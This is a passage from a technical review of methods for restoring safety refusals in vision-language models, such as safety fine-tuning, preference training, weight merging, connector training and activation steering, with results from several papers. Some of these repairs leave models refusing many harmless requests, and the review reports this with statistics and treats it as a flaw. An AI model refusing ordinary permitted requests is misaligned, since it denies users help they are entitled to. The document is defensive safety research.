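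| Repair | What it changes | Fault it can address | Can text-only answers change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning or preference training | Usually the language model's weights | Text-side and image-side loss | Yes |
| Weight merging | All merged weights | Text-side and image-side loss | Yes |
| Connector training | The connector | Image-side loss | No, if the backbone stays frozen |
| Run-time correction | Activations during each answer | Image-side loss | No, if it runs only when there is an image |

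Text-side loss also has a remedy that needs no training. A developer who still has the original backbone can send it every conversation that contains no image and use the vision-language model for the rest. This takes memory for a second set of weights and does not reduce image-side loss.

### Safety fine-tuning

Lee, Kim and colleagues tried to repair their LLaMA-2 model with VLGuard's training set, which teaches safe answers to requests with images. In one version they mixed VLGuard into visual instruction tuning, and in another they trained on it afterwards.

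| Model | Attack success, text (%) | Attack success, images (%) | Refusal of safe XSTest questions (%) | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, before vision | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| With vision, no safety data | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

Mixing in VLGuard fixed most of the failures on images with almost no downside, but it barely helped on text. VLGuard's examples all contain images, and its 2,000 training prompts are a tiny share of a mixture that includes hundreds of thousands of ordinary prompts. The model may have learned to refuse only when a harmful-looking picture is present. The 3.1% average also includes a much higher rate of 39.5% on SIUO, where harmless pictures and text are dangerous in combination.

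Training on VLGuard afterwards made the model safer on text than the original LLaMA-2 Chat, so much of its refusal must be new rather than recovered from the backbone. The model also refused many safe questions, but LLaMA-2 Chat already refused 68.0% of the same set. The increase is clearer with Vicuna, which refused 27.3% of the safe questions before vision was added and 92.8% after the VLGuard training.

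Nearly all of the fall in visual ability from 64.3 to 42.3 comes from one benchmark, MME, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. MME offers two choices per question, so guessing would score about 50. A score of 2.0 means that the model hardly ever answered in the expected form, perhaps because it refused or wrote something else. It lost only 5.2 and 2.8 points on the other two benchmarks, so it could still see reasonably well.

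Lee and colleagues conclude that safety training and visual training move the weights in different directions. When they gave the model harmful requests before and after each kind of further training, activations in the upper layers changed much more after safety training than after more visual chat training. But a model that has started refusing these requests must differ in its upper layers, whether or not the two kinds of training conflict. The mixed training failed to protect text, which is better evidence for their view, though the small share of safety data could also explain the failure.

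### Preference training on text or on images

For preference training, Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model built on Tulu-2, which had not been through RLHF. They trained it with DPO on either SafeRLHF, a set of text-only preference pairs, or SPA-VL, whose pairs include images.

| Training | Attack success, text (%) | Attack success, images (%) | Refusal of safe XSTest questions (%) | Visual ability |
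|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| Text-only preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| Preferences with images | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |

Training on text-only preferences hardly helped with images. Training on the pairs with images worked better even on text, but the two datasets differ in more than the presence of images, so the images may not be the reason. Training with images also made the model refuse nearly three times as many safe questions. The Vicuna version showed the same pattern, with attack success on images falling from 97.3% to 89.9% after text-only training and to 21.3% after training with images.

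The text-only training by Balaji and colleagues did seem to carry over to images, but it had also cut harmful answers to typed requests almost to zero. Text-only DPO left Tulu-2 answering 40.9% of harmful typed requests, so that model had much less refusal to carry over to images.

Preference training took about 18 hours on four H100 GPUs, compared with about one hour for fine-tuning on VLGuard.

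### Merging two sets of weights

Weight merging averages the weights of two models with the same architecture. Lee and colleagues merged the model trained on VLGuard afterwards, which was safe but too cautious, with a version trained on extra visual conversations:

θ_merged = α θ_safe + (1 − α) θ_chat

Here θ stands for all the weights, and α is the share given to the safer model. Setting α to 0.4 gave the best balance.

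Suppose one weight was 0.60 in the vision-language model from which both versions started. Safety training lowered it to 0.50 in one version, and chat training raised it to 0.80 in the other. The merged weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68, which equals the starting value plus 40% of the safety change and 60% of the chat change.

The merged LLaMA-2 model had an attack success rate of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, with a visual score of 61.6. It was as safe as the VLGuard model, although it received only 40% of the safety update. The full update seems to have been much larger than necessary, which might also explain some of the over-refusal. TIES and DARE, which are more elaborate merging methods, did slightly worse.

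In the Vicuna version, merging cut the refusal rate on safe questions from 92.8% to 31.1%, close to Vicuna's own 27.3%. Harmful answers stayed at about 1%. Visual ability recovered only partly, from 39.9 to 49.4, compared with 61.1 before the safety training.

Lee and colleagues chose α using the same benchmarks on which they then reported the merged model's good results, which is a reason for caution about those results. A developer should choose α using separate requests. Merging also doesn't strictly recover inherited refusals, because the safe model learned its refusals from VLGuard. Averaging the finished model with its original backbone would be a more direct way to try to recover them, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

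### Guiding image vectors with text

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make refusal carry over from text to images without any examples of refusing images. They first compared three vision-language models with their backbones. The finished models refused harmful text about as often as the backbones did but rarely refused pictures of the same things, so the fault in these tests was on the image side.

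Their method, text-guided alignment (TGA), changes how the model learns to represent images. For each training image it uses two texts. One is a caption written by LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the other is a related text that a search model retrieves from a collection of about 1.16 million. The model receives the retrieved text, the image and the question together. At every layer, training then adds this loss to the usual one for predicting the answer:

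loss = −cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(−[cos(I, C) − cos(R, C)]))

I, C and R are the average activations for the image, the caption and the retrieved text. The first term draws I towards C. The second adds a penalty when I is further from C than R is.

Suppose cos(R, C) is 0.6. If the image's similarity to its caption is 0.3, the loss is −0.3 + 0.85 = 0.55. If training raises the similarity to 0.8, the loss falls to −0.8 + 0.60 = −0.20. If the image of a gun produces activations like those of the words "a gun on a table", the layers that recognise harmful text are more likely to recognise the image too.

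TGA trains more than the connector. Xu and colleagues froze the language model in the first stage but trained all the weights during visual instruction tuning, so a developer who uses TGA needs to measure text-side loss as well.

Each model was asked to describe the harmful content in about 20,500 images of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography. The model trained with TGA refused an average of 21% of these requests across the seven categories, compared with about 1% for LLaVA-1.6, which is built on the same Mistral backbone. Mistral itself refused 34% when it received captions instead of the images.

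Visual ability didn't suffer. The TGA model scored 71.7 on science questions and 34.6 on MM-Vet, compared with 67.9 and 32.9 for a LLaVA-1.5 model trained for the comparison on the same backbone.

However, the retrieved text may improve safety directly, because the model also receives it when it answers. The collection includes 5,000 harmful texts, so the system could retrieve harmful words for a harmful picture, and these could trigger an ordinary text refusal. Xu and colleagues found that giving the retrieved text to LLaVA-1.5 improved its safety very little, and that TGA without retrieval still did better than LLaVA-1.5. The training therefore explains at least part of the gain. The main results don't measure over-refusal, so they don't show whether the model also refuses harmless requests, such as describing a photograph of a glass of wine.

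### Training the connector alone

A developer who wants to keep text-only answers unchanged can restore refusal by training only the connector. In *MMAligner*, Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with this approach. They trained each connector on 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with images, using a fixed refusal as the target for the harmful requests and penalizing changes to the model's answers to the harmless ones.

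The average refusal rate on 772 harmful MM-SafetyBench requests rose from 38.1% to 70.8%, while visual ability on MMBench fell by about 10%. For Llama 3.2 Vision, whose connector is its cross-attention layers, refusal rose only from 61.3% to 69.0% on MM-SafetyBench but from 67.9% to 94.5% on VLGuard.

LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate rose from 25.4% to 60.0%, but Llama Guard 3 Vision rated almost the same share of its answers harmless before and after (61.4% and 61.3%). The new refusals seem mostly to have replaced answers that were already harmless. This is consistent with Balaji and colleagues' finding that connector training had a weak effect on LLaVA-1.5.

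### Corrections at run time

CMRM, ShiftDC and MARS all apply corrections at run time, without changing the model's weights. In July 2026, *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* compared several such corrections on five models at three layers each. For each combination of model and layer, it used 47 to 65 harmful requests with images, all of which the model had refused as plain text.

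The researchers subtracted one of three directions from the activations: the average shift caused by a harmless image, a direction that separates refused from answered typed requests (which they call "CMRM-like"), or the extra shift that harmful images cause compared with harmless ones ("ShiftDC-like"). The labels are misleading, because CMRM as published removes an image's shift and ShiftDC calculates its direction with captions. The researchers also tested an instruction to ignore the image and a random direction of equal size.

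The table shows the percentage of requests refused, with corrections at the deepest layer tested in each model and the more emphatic of two instructions.

| Model | No correction | Image shift | Text direction | Harmful-image shift | Instruction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 27.7 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
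| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 66.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 89.6 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 76.6 | 23.4 |

The researchers formally tested only the image shift against chance, in a separate run on held-out requests. It beat the random direction at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B, and at the two deeper layers of the other two models. For the other corrections, with samples this small, a lead of about 20 points over the random direction is roughly enough to rule out chance. By that standard, the harmful-image shift worked on all five models. The text direction clearly worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, and was borderline on the other two. The instruction worked on both Qwen models and Pixtral-12B, but not on either LLaVA-1.5 model.

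No correction was best in every case, and a direction from one model can't repair another. Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-13B have activations with the same number of dimensions, but their image shifts point in almost unrelated directions, and swapping them recovered essentially no refusals. Calculating a new direction takes only minutes on one GPU, and calculating the image shift requires no harmful images.

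It is much clearer that removing the image shift increases refusal than by how much. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the refusal rate after removing the shift was 61.9% in one run and 34.9% in another. The measured gain also depends heavily on how refusals are identified. It averaged 41 points when they were counted by searching for refusal phrases, but 8 points when a language model judged the answers, because the language model had already counted 81% to 95% of the uncorrected answers as refusals.

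The corrections to activations lowered accuracy on English MMBench questions by at most 2.6 points. But the published scores for the image shift and the text direction are identical at every layer of every model, in both English and Chinese, although the two produced different refusal rates. The researchers may have applied the same direction twice by mistake, so the text direction's effect on accuracy is unclear. The audit also did not test harmless requests that look dangerous or any model with cross-attention.

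Zhang and colleagues found a far larger loss of visual ability when they reimplemented CMRM, ShiftDC and two similar methods, which lowered average MMBench scores by 21% to 32%. The strength of the corrections is a likely reason. Their versions of CMRM and ShiftDC changed every position in the input at double strength, while the audit scaled its corrections to the shift that an ordinary image causes. A developer should therefore start with a small correction and increase it only as long as visual ability does not decline.

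*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou et al., 2026) removed several harmful directions at once from the middle layers, using separate sets for image and text positions. Attack success fell from 25–40% to below 10% in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, and general ability fell by 2% to 8%.

All of these corrections share a practical weakness. Anyone who has an open model's weights can run it without the correction.

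### Calibrating the refusal boundary

MMAligner builds a similar correction into the weights. Zhang and colleagues calculate a refusal direction d from typed requests, at the layer where refused and harmless requests differ most. They then take 20 harmless requests with images and push each request's activation along d until the model refuses. The median push, τ, is their estimate of the refusal boundary for images.

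To check that the direction mattered, they applied a push of size τ to 50 other harmless requests per model. Pushing along d turned between 68% and 92% of the answers into refusals, but pushing the opposite way or at right angles to d turned no more than 18% into refusals.

The distance of a request from the boundary is

δ = d · (h − μ) − τ

where h is its activation and μ is the average activation of harmless requests with images. A positive δ means that the request lies on the refusal side. For harmful requests, training minimises

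0.5 · log(1 + exp(−δ)) + 0.05 · max(0, δ)²

The first term pushes the request over the boundary, and the second stops it from going too far. The two balance at a δ of about 1.2, just inside the refusal side. Training keeps the activations of harmless requests close to their original values in alternate steps. The method uses low-rank updates and only 200 pairs of requests.

Refusal on the 772 MM-SafetyBench requests rose to between 99% and 100% in all four models tested, including Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses cross-attention layers. The average MMBench score fell by about 1.1%. On SaLAD, a set of everyday safety problems unlike the training requests, refusal rose from 23.8% to 75.0%. The SaLAD result is probably a better guide to what a developer can expect.

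Zhang and colleagues describe the method as reactivating refusals that the model already has. That can't be the whole explanation for LLaVA-1.5, because calibration made it stricter with images than it had been with text. The model had refused only 41.6% of the typed versions, but after calibration it refused every image version.

Over-refusal was low after calibration, with at most 3.3% of harmless requests with images refused. But the reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 60 requests, and it isn't clear that these looked dangerous enough to trigger a refusal. A developer should also repeat the text-only tests, because the low-rank updates affect requests without images too.

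After further training on 1,000 ordinary visual instructions, the calibrated models still refused 83% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 44% for models repaired by ordinary fine-tuning.

### Repairs on models that can reason before answering

Many recent models let the user choose whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B were less safe in reasoning mode. Attack success on the difficult USB-Hard benchmark was 14 to 22 points higher with reasoning than without.

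Wang and colleagues applied seven existing repairs to these models, so their study is a useful outside test of those methods. MIRage, presented at a conference in 2026, fine-tunes the model on safe answers. SafeGRPO, also from 2026, uses reinforcement learning with safety rewards. They also tested their own method, DuoAlign.

DuoAlign samples four answers in each mode and scores them. A safe final answer to a harmful request scores 0.6, and an unsafe one scores −1. Reasoning that contains harmful content gets −0.4 even if the final answer is safe. For harmless requests, the reward favours answering over refusing.

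Reinforcement learning of this kind reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so it learns nothing from a group in which all answers score the same. DuoAlign gets round this by comparing the modes. Suppose that all four reasoned answers are unsafe and all four direct answers are safe. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is 0.8, and each reasoned answer receives

0.5 × (−1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −1

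The method thus uses the safer mode to determine the direction in which to adjust the other. But removing this comparison lowered the overall result by only half a point, so most of the improvement comes from other parts of the method.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B. A harmful request counts as safe only if both modes respond safely, and a harmless one counts as answered only if neither mode refuses.

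| Repair | Harmful requests safe (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Harmonic mean | Change in visual score, reasoning / direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 86.5 | 55.1 | – |
| VLGuard | 91.7 | 3.7 | 7.1 | −11.3 / −8.1 |
| MIRage | 79.6 | 59.5 | 68.1 | −0.9 / −5.7 |
| SafeGRPO | 46.9 | 81.9 | 59.6 | +0.4 / −0.1 |
| DuoAlign | 67.6 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 0.0 / +0.1 |

VLGuard made the model almost useless on harmless requests that look suspicious. The result was even worse than on LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, partly because a stricter rule required the model to answer in both modes.

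Of the seven existing methods, MIRage had the best balance on USB-Hard for all three models. DuoAlign beat it by about 6 points on Qwen3.5-4B and 4 on Qwen3.5-9B, but by only half a point on Gemma 4 E4B, and DuoAlign's developers ran the test. MIRage prevented more harmful answers, while DuoAlign refused fewer harmless requests and did less damage to visual ability, so the choice between them also depends on the use.

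Both methods change the language model, but the harmful requests in this comparison contained images, so a developer can't assume from these results that either method restores refusal on plain text.

### Choosing a repair and testing it again

1. Compare typed refusals with the backbone's. If they have fallen, send text-only conversations to the original backbone or, where the design allows it, turn off the low-rank weights when there is no image. If the product needs a single set of weights, use safety training that includes typed requests as well as images. Merging can then reduce the over-refusal that this training causes.

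2. If the loss appears only with images, confirm that the model can describe them. A model that can't needs better visual training before any work on refusal.

3. Try a run-time correction next, since it takes minutes to calculate and is easy to undo. Calculate it for the exact model, and compare it with a random direction of the same size. If it works and the developer controls the server, it may be enough.

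4. If users will have the weights, or the correction costs too much visual ability, build the repair into the model. Connector training suits a developer who must keep text-only answers unchanged, particularly with large cross-attention layers. Calibration needs little data and suits a model that already refuses typed requests well. If the model misses harm that arises only from a picture and its caption together, it probably needs training on such combinations, with similar harmless ones alongside.

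5. Repeat the four matched conditions with both harmful and harmless requests, using requests that played no part in choosing the repair. Look for a rise in the separation d′, not just a fall in the refusal threshold c. Test visual ability with open questions as well as multiple choice, and repeat the checks on moral judgement, honesty and fairness.

6. Run the tests in every mode that users can select, and again after any later fine-tuning.
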